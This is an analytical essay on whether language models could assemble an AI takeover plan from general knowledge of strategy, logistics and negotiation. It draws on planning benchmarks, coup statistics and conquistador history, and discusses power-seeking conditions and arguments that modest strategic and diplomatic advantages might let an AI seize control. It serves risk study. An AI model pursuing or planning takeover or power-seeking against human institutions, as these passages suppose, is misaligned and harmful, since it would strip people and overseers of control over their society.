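# Whether language models could compose a takeover plan from general knowledge of strategy, logistics and negotiation

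## What it means to compose a plan no text describes

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of human writing and then produces new text, computer code or actions on a computer. That writing covers war, supply, diplomacy and the running of large organisations at great length. It contains no record of an AI system taking control of a society, because that has never happened. People who worry about AI takeover and people who think the worry is overdone therefore disagree partly about whether a model could combine what it learned about separate subjects into a workable takeover plan.

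Takeover here means that an AI system, or several acting together, gains control over a society against the will of its people and institutions. This is narrower than "loss of control", a term from the International AI Safety Report 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report on the legal blog Inside Privacy, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, and lists the ability to execute long-term plans among its possible causes. A program that nobody can switch off would fit that description even if it had no control over a society.

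Whether a model needs direct examples to learn takeover skills affects how much warning people would get. Models can learn deception from the many lies, cover stories and confidence tricks in human text. If takeover skills also need direct examples, they may arrive long after skill at deception. If general skills are enough, the gap could be short. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models pursuing unintended aims was low in July 2026. They had only the company's internal report as evidence, and their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, rather than that safeguards or training had made the models safe. That judgment holds only while the models lack those capabilities, so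 it is important to know how they could acquire them.

### Two arguments

In *The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that developers remove the flaws that hurt a system in its own line of work and leave the rest. Titotal compares the remaining flaws to Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories, which never hurt his chess, and so expects even a very general AI to be especially flawed at things nobody built it for, including conquest. A commenter named Erich replied that developers will train AI for many of the abilities that conquest needs anyway, such as strategic planning, getting people to do things and running large organisations. Erich thought taking control over humans has a lot in common with running a multinational corporation, which people will certainly want AI to do. Cotra starts from a similar scenario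 in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, in which developers train one model to master a wide variety of hard tasks at once.

It helps to have the two positions as premises, so that a piece of evidence can count for or against a particular one. The scarcity argument runs:

1. A model becomes good at a task roughly to the extent that its training held usable examples of that task or of close relatives.
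2. Human text holds few usable examples of an AI takeover: no true accounts, and stories that skip the working details.
3. Practice does not fill the gap, because developers do not set models the task of taking over a society and reward success.
4. So models will be poor at takeover even when they are good at much else, deception included.

The recombination argument runs:

5. A takeover plan consists of parts, such as estimating supplies or making a credible offer, and models learn those parts from other subjects.
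6. Models can put familiar parts together in combinations that training never showed them.
7. They can still do this at the length, and with the number of cross-connections, that a takeover plan would need.
8. So a model could compose such a plan without having seen one.

Both sides can accept premise 2. Premise 1 depends heavily on what counts as "close relatives". There are many histories of coups and conquests, and someone who counts those as close relatives of an AI takeover has given up most of the scarcity argument. Premise 3 concerns reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries tasks and developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. Erich doesn't dispute premise 3 as worded, but replies that companies reward most of the ingredients of takeover even though nobody rewards takeover itself. Titotal's own reason differs a little from premise 1, since it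 depends on which flaws developers bother to fix and not on how much text exists, but it leads to much the same conclusion.

Premises 6 and 7 are separate because a model could satisfy one but not the other. A model's success at combining two skills in a paragraph is weak evidence that it could combine forty skills over a year.

### Parts, plans and execution

Here, a skill is a reusable ability that an examiner can test alone. Composition means using two or more skills or facts together so that the result of one feeds into or constrains another. For example, sound advice on trucks followed by sound advice on ceasefires is just a list, but it becomes a composition when the number of trucks changes what the ceasefire has to permit.

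Compositional generalization is success on combinations of familiar parts that did not occur together in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) illustrates it with a toy language of commands. The training examples translate "jump twice after run" into RUN JUMP JUMP, and "run and turn left" into RUN LTURN. The test command is "jump twice and turn left", and the right answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN. The words and the rule for joining two commands with "and" are familiar, and only the pairing is new. Formally, each type of example is a set of parts plus a rule for joining them, and no type may appear in both the training set and the test set. Researchers can guarantee this with a toy language but hardly with a model trained on much of the internet, which is why so many experiments on the subject use artificial tasks.

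Discussions of AI planning often treat three different abilities as one. The first is knowing the parts, which an ordinary exam in logistics or bargaining can test. The second is writing a coherent plan, in which the dates, quantities and promises are consistent with each other. The third is carrying out the plan against opponents, whose response to each move changes the problem while the planner is still solving it.

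A chain of thought and a harness help a model write and carry out a plan. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before it answers. A harness is the software around the model that stores information, runs tools and splits work into separate model calls. A model and its harness may therefore compose a plan together, so a test of the model alone can understate what the two can do.

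The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cuts the matter more finely in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. A system counts as trying to take over, on his account, only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. Among the prerequisites he lists are these:

- the capability to search over plans, choose between them and execute them
- behaviour that such planning actually drives in the case at hand
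- enough coherence over time that the system later does what it earlier chose
- a search that includes takeover plans in the first place

A model might have the capability and lack any of the other items. Carlsmith illustrates the last item with a person sent out for coffee, who does not consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it and would reject the idea at once if it came up. So if a model never produces a takeover plan, that is only weak evidence that it could not. And if a model writes an excellent plan on request, we learn little about whether it would ever act on that plan.

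Carlsmith also points out that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. If that were true, a crude plan would be enough, and how well the AI composed it would hardly matter. The quality of the plan matters most when takeover is difficult and only a few routes are open, because a mismatch between two steps is then likely to make the plan fail.

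### How new is new?

A plan that no text describes can be new in at least three ways. It may put familiar steps in a new order. For example, a relief agency that has always surveyed the road before hiring drivers might hire local drivers first and let them choose the road. It may combine fields that are usually separate, as when doctors and negotiators time a truce to fit a vaccination campaign. Or it may contain a kind of step that nobody has described, as cargo insurance must once have been when somebody first sold a promise to pay for goods if they sank.

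*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of mathematics problems for testing models, uses a related division adapted from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's work on creativity. Its "exploratory" problems apply a known method to a bigger case. For example, a model that has practised counting rectangles inside an octagon must count them inside a twelve-sided figure. "Compositional" problems need two methods that the model learned separately, such as finding a greatest common divisor and factorising a polynomial. "Transformative" problems need a different way of thinking. For example, a model that has learned to count words by going through the cases one by one must instead count too many and subtract the excess.

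These categories fit plans only loosely. The compositional category covers both new orders and new mixtures. Size is a separate category, and a plan for a whole society would be very large. The transformative problems also require less novelty than a step nobody has described, because overcounting and subtracting is a standard trick that is new only relative to the practice problems.

The difference matters for premise 5. If every step of a takeover is of a familiar kind, the recombination argument requires only that models combine and order known steps in new ways. Titotal has in mind a more demanding scenario, from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the AI must, among other things, invent microscopic factories from scratch. Skill at combining known steps would not be enough for that. Erich's list of abilities that developers may train for includes engineering and research into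 powerful new technologies, but titotal thinks an invention like the microscopic factory would also take a great deal of trial and error. Some of the disagreement about whether models can compose a takeover plan is therefore about what the plan would have to contain.

### The dependency graph

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise way to describe the gap between having the parts of a plan and having the plan. It represents a task as a dependency graph, in which each node is one use of a skill and an arrow from one node to another means that the later step needs the earlier step's result. The arrows never form a loop, and a single last node gives the answer.

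At each node, the model assembles an input from the local facts of the task and the results of every node that points there, then applies the skill to that input. The paper's running example is a binary search tree, a branching structure that keeps items in order. To build one from the numbers 1, 2 and 3, a program inserts 1 into an empty tree, inserts 2 into the result, and then inserts 3 into the result of that. This task has three nodes, two arrows and one skill. Assembling the input is easy here because each step needs only the tree left by the previous step. In larger tasks, assembling the input often goes wrong, and a test of the skill alone doesn't cover it.

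The framework has three levels:

- **Level I, one skill repeated in a chain.** The difficulty is length, since one early slip spoils everything after it.
- **Level II, several skills in a chain.** The model must also switch skills, and turn the output of one into something the next can use.
- **Level III, branches that merge.** One result feeds several later steps, and some steps wait for several earlier results.

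A chain of thought has to lay the graph out as a sequence of steps. If the graph is a simple chain, this adds no difficulty, because each step needs only the result just before it. Where branches merge, the model must retrieve results from further back, match them up and combine them. Evidence from levels I and II therefore bears mostly on premise 6, while premise 7 needs evidence from long level III tasks.

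### A convoy to a besieged city

In an invented case, a relief agency has to bring 240 tonnes of flour into a besieged city. The terms of the truce depend on the number of trucks, because the besieging army wants to inspect each one. The number of trucks depends on the route, because trucks can carry less on the mountain road than on the valley road. The route depends on the truce, because the army decides which road to leave open.

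Arrows drawn like that form a circle, which is not allowed under the definition. The planner has to split the circle into successive rounds, so that the route in round one and the route in round two are separate nodes.

| Round | Route | Load per truck | Trucks | The army's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valley | 20 tonnes | 12 | Refuses the valley road, offers one day on the mountain road |
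| 2 | Mountain | 8 tonnes | 30 | Can inspect only 20 trucks a day, offers a second day |
| 3 | Mountain | 8 tonnes | 15, each making the trip on both days | Accepts |

Each step is easy on its own. The planner finds the truck count by division and reads the load limit off the map. The difficulty is in combining the results. In round three, the truck count depends on the mountain road's load limit, the second day the army offered in round two, and the original 240 tonnes. Suppose the planner switches to the mountain road after round one but keeps the old figure of 12 trucks. The army has no reason to object to such a short convoy. The division that gave 12, the choice of road and the truce are all sound, but on the one day agreed the convoy delivers 96 tonnes, two fifths of what the city needs. Testing arithmetic, map reading and bargaining separately would not catch the error.

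He and colleagues show that a model's chance of failing a combined task is at most its error rate on single skills multiplied by a "coverage factor", which is large when the situations that come up along the way are rare in single-skill training. At its smallest, the factor equals the number of steps. The convoy takes ten steps, counting the final check, so with an error rate of 2 percent the limit is then 20 percent (if the errors are independent, the actual figure is about 18). That limit is tolerable, but for a hundred steps it would be 200 percent, which is useless because no chance of failure can exceed 100 percent.

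Merging makes matters worse by raising the factor, because the combination of earlier results needed at one node may hardly ever occur in single-skill training. Branching adds another problem. Several different steps can be ready at once, which never happens in single-skill training, and in that case even perfect performance on the parts doesn't guarantee anything about performance on the whole. A model may still do well without a guarantee, but the same researchers' experiments on small models suggest similar difficulties.

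The convoy doesn't fully fit the framework of He and colleagues, who assume that a skill gives one correct output for each input, as insertion into a tree does. The planner can't calculate the army's answer, and has to either guess it from a desk or wait for it in the field. The army may also reconsider once the trucks are on the road. No one knows at the start how many rounds the bargaining will take, so the planner has to begin without knowing the size of the graph.

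## The case that scarce examples limit takeover planning

Language models do best on subjects that people have written about at length. For example, they write code well, and programmers have published an enormous amount of working code. The closest precedents for an AI takeover are cases of people seizing power, and a defender of the scarcity argument can give good reasons why a model would learn little even from those.

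Language models have few examples of takeovers to learn from. *Seizing Power*, a book on military coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, counts 471 attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. A couple of hundred successes is a very small sample by the standards of machine learning. Each success also depended on a particular army, ruler and year, so it might be hard for a model to tell which features caused it and which were incidental.

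Coup plotters, who know the most about how takeovers are planned, are also unreliable sources. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), a podcast interview, Singh recalled plotters who explained very convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic. He then found out that they had been plotting, or at least entertaining the idea, years earlier. Plotters who lose often leave no account. A model trained on the survivors' accounts would learn their excuses along with the facts.

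Much of the skill needed to plan a takeover may never have been written down. An experienced negotiator can tell from a pause that the other side is about to give way, but would struggle to explain how. Judging whom to trust with a secret is probably as hard to explain.

Unlike a bread recipe, a takeover plan becomes less useful once it is published, because opponents can read it too. A plan that surprised a government in 1960 was in the newspapers within days, and later governments have had decades to prepare for it. More text wouldn't solve this problem, since opponents can also learn from every successful method that somebody writes up.

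### Planning as retrieval

Scarce examples would matter little if models could work out a plan from scratch, so the scarcity argument also depends on how models plan. The best-known account comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who was not writing about takeover. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that language models cannot plan, or check their own plans, by themselves. They proposed treating the models as approximate sources of knowledge and pairing them with separate programs that check the results. On this view, a model asked for a plan retrieves something that resembles plans it has seen. The result reads well, and it works if the new problem is similar enough to the old ones.

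Kambhampati tested the idea on Blocks World, a standard puzzle in which a planner has to restack blocks into a given arrangement. He reported in Communications of the ACM that GPT-4 got about 30 percent of the plans right. This was better than earlier models, but the improvement could have come from better retrieval. To find out, the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. The new names make no difference to a program that searches for a plan, because the puzzle is the same, but they should badly hurt a program that relies on familiar words. Early language models failed almost completely on the disguised puzzles.

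*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 new tasks in eight kinds of puzzle, many much harder than those in earlier tests. The models got each task twice, once with ordinary names and once with random strings in their place. They had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers also ran several classical planners, which are programs that search systematically through possible sequences of actions. The table gives the number of tasks each system solved.

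| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Familiar words still help every model that can do the tasks at all, which partly supports premise 1, the claim that performance follows examples. But they help less as models improve. Without the familiar names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6 percent fewer.

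Memory could still explain part of this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzles from their structure alone, even with every name disguised. But the number of tasks it solved fell by a net seven in each group, from 141 to 134 on the puzzles it never recognised and from 104 to 97 on the ones it did. If its success depended mainly on recognition, the drop should have been much larger on the puzzles it never recognised.

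The 2024 claim that models can't plan by themselves is therefore false as worded. It is less clear how far the result applies beyond these tests, because each task came with a complete list of the permitted actions and their effects, and nobody was trying to stop the planner. The models also did best on tasks where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Rovers, one of the puzzles about logistics and limited resources, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of 45 tasks, while the best classical planner solved 34.

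Kambhampati's view has changed somewhat. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati still describes what models do as approximate retrieval, but places it "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. Part of the evidence is an experiment in which Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Kambhampati thinks models have improved so much at code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which lets training reward the ones that pass. The model then absorbs enough examples of the steps, on this account, to put together a plausible result.

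This supports the scarcity argument better than counting texts does. A developer can test a program by running it many times, but nobody can test takeover plans by staging coups. However, the word "stitch" weakens the argument considerably, because a plan that a model stitches together from retrieved pieces is still a composition if the pieces fit. Whether the process counts as reasoning makes little difference to the risk of takeover.

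### Known roads and new ones

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of AI tests, has a different objection. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet distinguishes skill, which means handling familiar challenges, from intelligence, which means coping with unfamiliar ones, and compares skill to travelling on an existing road network. "Memorization works, as long as you don't need to adapt to novelty," Chollet said in February 2024, in a remark the programmer Simon Willison collected on a weblog. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a conference talk abstract, Chollet (2025) added that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, had stopped making progress on true generalization.

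If that's right, a model trying to plan an AI takeover would probably struggle, because it would have few relevant examples to draw on. Chollet isn't talking about takeover, but he has made the general claim testable with ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules, and even what counts as winning, by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but most AI systems could not when the test came out in early 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*.

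By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward its own notes. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels and wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game in a compact shorthand of its own.

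Agents can also learn new games without a company's most powerful model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built agents on an openly available model, ran them for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access, and reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Frieder did not train the model on the test games. The agents learned each game as they played by keeping files of the rules they had confirmed and the ideas they had ruled out.

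So models can now adapt to novelty, at least in small worlds where a player can try things and see what happens. They can't experiment on a society that way, because a failed attempt may alert everyone. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, accepts reports that the model is a genuine advance but regards its robustness as the key unknown. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to perform best where someone can verify the answer. Marcus and Kambhampati now rely on much the same point about checking. This objection is narrower than those sceptics made in 2024, and it clearly applies to a takeover plan.

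### Acting out a story

Some participants in online forums about AI safety argue that if a model tried to take over because its training text is full of stories in which AIs do that, it would be playing a part. It would use the methods in the stories rather than invent completely new ones, and it would not put its full ability into the attempt. They expect the result would be inconvenient but probably not catastrophic. A related and more tentative suggestion is that language models' knowledge is less abstract than people's and more tied to familiar characters. If so, even very capable models might be limited to the ways human writers have discussed takeover, including the mistakes.

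Both suggestions are conjectures, and the argument about playing a part depends on why the model acts. People who make this argument are much more worried about a model that seeks control as a means to some other goal, since that model would really be trying. Playing a part doesn't necessarily limit skill, either. A model that plays an accountant in a story can still add up the figures correctly. Developers could filter the stories out of the training data, but this would not remove the model's knowledge of logistics and bargaining.

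### Counting coups

For coups, at least, researchers have measured how scarce the examples are. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events and checked them against news archives and other historical sources. They kept only open and illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the head of the government, which left 457 attempts in 94 states. Of these attempts, 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded, meaning that the perpetrators held power for at least seven days.

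| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

The record has grown since then. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses later versions of the data, counts 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024. Powell and Thyne still maintain the list, and in August 2026 they added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions.

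A success rate of about one half overstates the chances of a typical plot. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours, because the press often misses them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. Their total therefore omits plotters who gave up or whom the police arrested first. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a larger registry that runs from 1945 to early 2026, includes known conspiracies. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54 percent for attempts alone and 41 percent with the conspiracies included. Counting undiscovered conspiracies would lower it further.

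The figures also bear on the claim that opponents adapt. Coup attempts became much rarer after the mid-1960s, as one would expect if governments had learned to protect themselves, though there may be other reasons, such as fewer people wanting to try. But the success rate didn't fall with the number of attempts. Of the 18 attempts that Powell and Thyne counted from 2003 to 2010, 12 succeeded. Plotters may have learned something too, or become choosier about when to act.

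The complaint about survivors' accounts is only partly right. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) has well over a hundred pages on failed attempts and only about three on successful ones, although scholars typically don't study failed coups, according to a review of Singh's book in War on the Rocks. Singh interviewed participants for some 300 hours and caught the misleading accounts by comparing what people said with what they had done. A model given the scholarship as well as the memoirs also gets some of these corrections.

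Singh's explanation of why coups succeed or fail shows what scholars can learn from a few hundred cases. Earlier writers had treated coups either as battles or as a violent kind of election. Singh treats them as coordination games, in which each person does best by doing what the others do, as when drivers choose a side of the road. Soldiers in the middle of a coup can't easily tell whether it has a chance, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how dangerous it is for them to choose the wrong side, so each soldier acts on what he or she expects the others to do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that this explanation owes much to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

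This account partly supports the scarcity argument, because the expectations that decided a coup existed for a few hours in the minds of particular officers, and archives hold no more than traces of them. But economists explain bank runs in a similar way, so a model could learn the general principle, that people act on what they expect others to do, without reading about any coups.

### What the record contains and lacks

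Coups are also only one part of what people have written about gaining control. Histories of conquest are far more numerous, and they cover matters that a count of coups leaves out, such as supplying an army and governing an unwilling population for years afterwards. Corporate takeovers are well documented too, because buyers of listed companies have to file papers, the losers sometimes sue, and business schools teach the famous fights as case studies. Plenty of text is therefore relevant to Erich's comparison between controlling people and running a multinational corporation, although a company that wins a takeover fight can rely on courts to enforce the result, and an AI that had seized a society could not.

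Fiction about AI is also plentiful. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, robots destroy almost all of humanity, but most of the war happens offstage, so the play leaves out the parts a planner would need.

One of several gaps in these examples is control of many states at once. Powell and Thyne's cases each concern one government, and even the largest empires never controlled all the major powers of their day. Under the definition used here, a takeover requires control of only one society, so this gap matters less than it would for a plan to control the world. But other countries might well respond differently to an AI than to a general, and there are no past cases of their responding to an AI takeover.

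The planners in the historical record were also all human. Everyone in Powell and Thyne's data began with a position inside the state and colleagues who already knew them, and they needed other people throughout. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which is about small groups using AI to seize power, notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, and argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace them all. If so, getting frightened people to expect the same winner, the central problem in Singh's account, might matter much less. The historical record would then be a poor guide, but partly because it would make a takeover look harder than it is.

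The record also contains little about modern defences, or about the kinds of state that have the most elaborate ones. A review in Lawfare cites Singh's finding that 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. Powell and Thyne found only 12 attempts in Europe in 61 years, of which only four succeeded. Governments and companies keep many details of their current security secret, and defences designed specifically against AI systems are too new to have much history. Better planning skill might make up for the other gaps, but it can't supply these missing facts. A model would have to look for them, and doing so could expose it.

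## The case that general knowledge can be recombined into such a plan

Missing facts handicap human conquerors too, but some have won anyway. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, Europeans had known about the Americas for less than thirty years, and he had heard little more than rumours of the empire he meant to conquer. Two years later he ruled its capital. People who make the recombination argument cite such cases as evidence that a capable planner can learn what it needs along the way. They also expect models to combine skills well for more general reasons, based on simple counting and on how developers train models.

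### More combinations than texts

People often ask language models for things nobody has written before, such as a lease for a beehive, or a hospital rota that allows for both Ramadan and a rail strike. A model can't have memorised all the answers. Suppose there are 1,000 skills and a task needs ten of them. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten. If a model was trained on ten billion documents, and each one demonstrated 20 skills, the documents would contain at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ different groups of ten, which is less than one in a hundred million of the total.

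A model that did well on randomly chosen groups of skills would therefore need some general way of combining them, and computer scientists have built a mathematical theory on similar counting. But people don't choose tasks at random. Most requests need skills that are often used together, and a model might handle those while failing at nearly all other combinations. Memorisation can't cover every combination, but we can't work out from the counting how many a real model has mastered.

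### Why varied training might produce a planner

Cotra explains why training might push a model towards a general method. A program that must predict many kinds of text very accurately has to learn principles that hold across all of them, such as how causes produce effects and how people think. It can then apply those principles to situations that were not in its training. Easier tasks allow shortcuts that would not work here. A program that only has to predict many kinds of text fairly well can use crude statistics about language, and one that has to be very good at a single narrow kind, such as wedding announcements in the New York Times, can memorise every sentence. Cotra contrasts early language models, which responded fairly sensibly to unfamiliar instructions, with programs that played the video games StarCraft and Dota and had arguably memorised long sequences of moves.

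Cotra's 2022 essay follows an imaginary model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Reinforcement learning then trains it on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics puzzles, games, software and business advice. The reward for business advice depends partly on how promising the ideas sound and partly on how well things go for people who follow them. By the end, Alex is what Cotra calls a "generally competent creative planner", able to pursue long-term goals in situations unlike any it has practised.

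Cotra presents that outcome as a premise of the story, not a finding. She defends it partly by assuming that the company keeps training until Alex can transform scientific research, then reasoning that such a model must be able to plan because the engineers would not have settled for less. This is a good reason to expect developers to want general planning skill and to keep working until they get it, but it is weaker evidence that varied tasks will produce that skill. Cotra herself thought it more likely that progress would be slower and that different models would do different parts of the work.

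### Being able to plan and acting on a plan

In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith also expects developers to build capable planners, because a good assistant or employee has to plan well, whether designing an experiment or running a company. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions for seeking power.

Carlsmith again separates the ability to plan from behaviour that planning drives, since a model that can write an effective plan may still produce text without choosing it for its consequences. Similarly, a person who could plan a bank robbery still brushes their teeth out of habit. The recombination argument concerns only the ability, and doesn't address Carlsmith's further conditions about motives and incentives. For example, the AI must care about some outcome in the world over a long enough period to gain power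 and then use it. He sees little commercial reason to build AIs that care about the unlimited future, although a task such as helping a company grow over five years needs a fairly long horizon.

To illustrate incentives, Carlsmith imagines an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and she would have to live on the run afterwards. Her choice depends on how much she likes her current life, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

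Planning skill also affects this choice. If the employee found a plan with a 90 percent chance of success, the theft would tempt her more even though her values hadn't changed. Similarly, skill at composing plans could make a weak motive for takeover enough for an AI to act on, though it doesn't give the AI that motive.

A planner may also overlook a plan it would have liked. Carlsmith's example in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* is a sociopath who feels no guilt but never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour. The sociopath has the motive and the necessary skills but hasn't combined them into a plan. A model could miss a plan in the same way, and a prompt from outside might be enough to make it think of one.

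### Three conquests

The best-known historical evidence comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he argues that it is too simple to model conquest as requiring the winner to have more power than everyone else combined. The table summarises his counterexamples, which come from an earlier essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020).

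| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |
| European force | About 500 at first, 1,000 in the final assault | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Period | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572, including later rebellions | 1506–1513 |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 in the final assault | Some of the Inca generals | Gained by exploiting local conflicts |
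| Epidemics | Smallpox during the war | Plague before the Spaniards arrived | Played no part |

Kokotajlo gives technology some of the credit, but doubts that it was enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and left, even though they knew the country far better than he did. He thinks they would have lacked the invaders' skill at strategy and diplomacy. The invaders knew how to win allies, which promises they could break and how to talk their way out of hopeless positions. He concludes that to take over, an AI might need only the kind of modest advantage that the invaders had over their opponents, not godlike technology or irresistible powers of persuasion.

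### Disease, allies and luck

Kokotajlo notes that he isn't a historian, and readers soon objected that he had neglected disease. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that epidemics had wrecked the Aztec and Inca empires before the decisive battles. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his successor, and two surviving sons then fought a civil war that had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. Barnett added that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no more technologically advanced than the Aztecs and Incas. He attributed the difference to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases.

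Kokotajlo added a caveat that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long history books. His main reply is that disease didn't help Afonso. *Conquerors* (2016), Imperial & Global Forum's review of a book by Roger Crowley, agrees.

However, Afonso's success has other explanations. According to a New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak*, by the political scientist Jason Sharman, Europeans gained control of the sea largely by default, because the Asian powers were mostly interested in land. On land, the Europeans often had to defer to those powers. Afonso also wanted ports and trade routes and never tried to conquer whole empires. His conquest is therefore the one that least resembles control over a society, even though it is also the one that owed nothing to disease.

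Local allies are a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's reading. By his own figures, Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent or less of the army that took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples. So some of the planning must have come from people who had lived beside the Aztecs all their lives and had their own reasons for fighting them.

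Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero. The Posthumous Faces of Hernando Cortés*, adds that writers have traditionally credited Cortés with the political divisions among his opponents. The usual story of his brilliance goes back to his own letters to the king and a book by his secretary. Restall finds the image of Cortés as master of events absurd. He thinks Cortés's greatest achievement may have been surviving the war, in which about two thirds of the Spanish invaders died.

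Luck must explain part of each victory, but it can't easily explain why several came from the same corner of Europe within a few decades. Kokotajlo makes this point and adds that the conquistadors had few failures, which is wrong for the Americas as a whole. Pedro de Mendoza's expedition to the Río de la Plata lost most of its members within a year. Hennessy (1993), in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors*, lists many other failures. Spaniards fought the nomadic Chichimecs of northern Mexico for 40 years without subduing them, then turned to conciliation. The Araucanians of southern Chile held out until the 1880s, and expeditions into the jungle usually ended in disaster.

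The peoples who resisted conquest for centuries mostly had no central government for an invader to capture. The Aztecs and Incas did, and their subjects already farmed the land and paid tribute to a ruler.

### A new combination or a practised one?

The conquistadors knew how to capture a government because they had been doing it for generations. *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion* (Kicza, 1992) reports that the standard Spanish approach from the Canary Islands onwards was to seize the local ruler and govern through him and the existing hierarchy. When Cortés seized Montezuma and Pizarro seized Atahualpa, chroniclers of the time didn't treat either act as a great innovation.

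The rest of the enterprise was just as familiar. Leaders were normally respected veterans of the Indies, preferably men who had commanded others against native societies. They organised each expedition as a company in which a man with a horse received a double share. An expedition that reached rich territory typically founded a town, had the town council declare independence from the governor who had sponsored the voyage, and sent an agent to Spain for royal approval. Cortés's founding of Veracruz is the most famous example. The systems of forced labour that followed also had precedents in Spain and Portugal.

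So the conquistadors had practised combining the skills as well as using each one. Hennessy still stresses the conquest's originality, because no European power since the crusader kingdom of Jerusalem had tried to build an empire so far from home, but that novelty is mostly one of scale and distance. In the terms of the OMEGA mathematics problems, the conquest resembles applying a known method to a bigger case more than combining methods in a new way.

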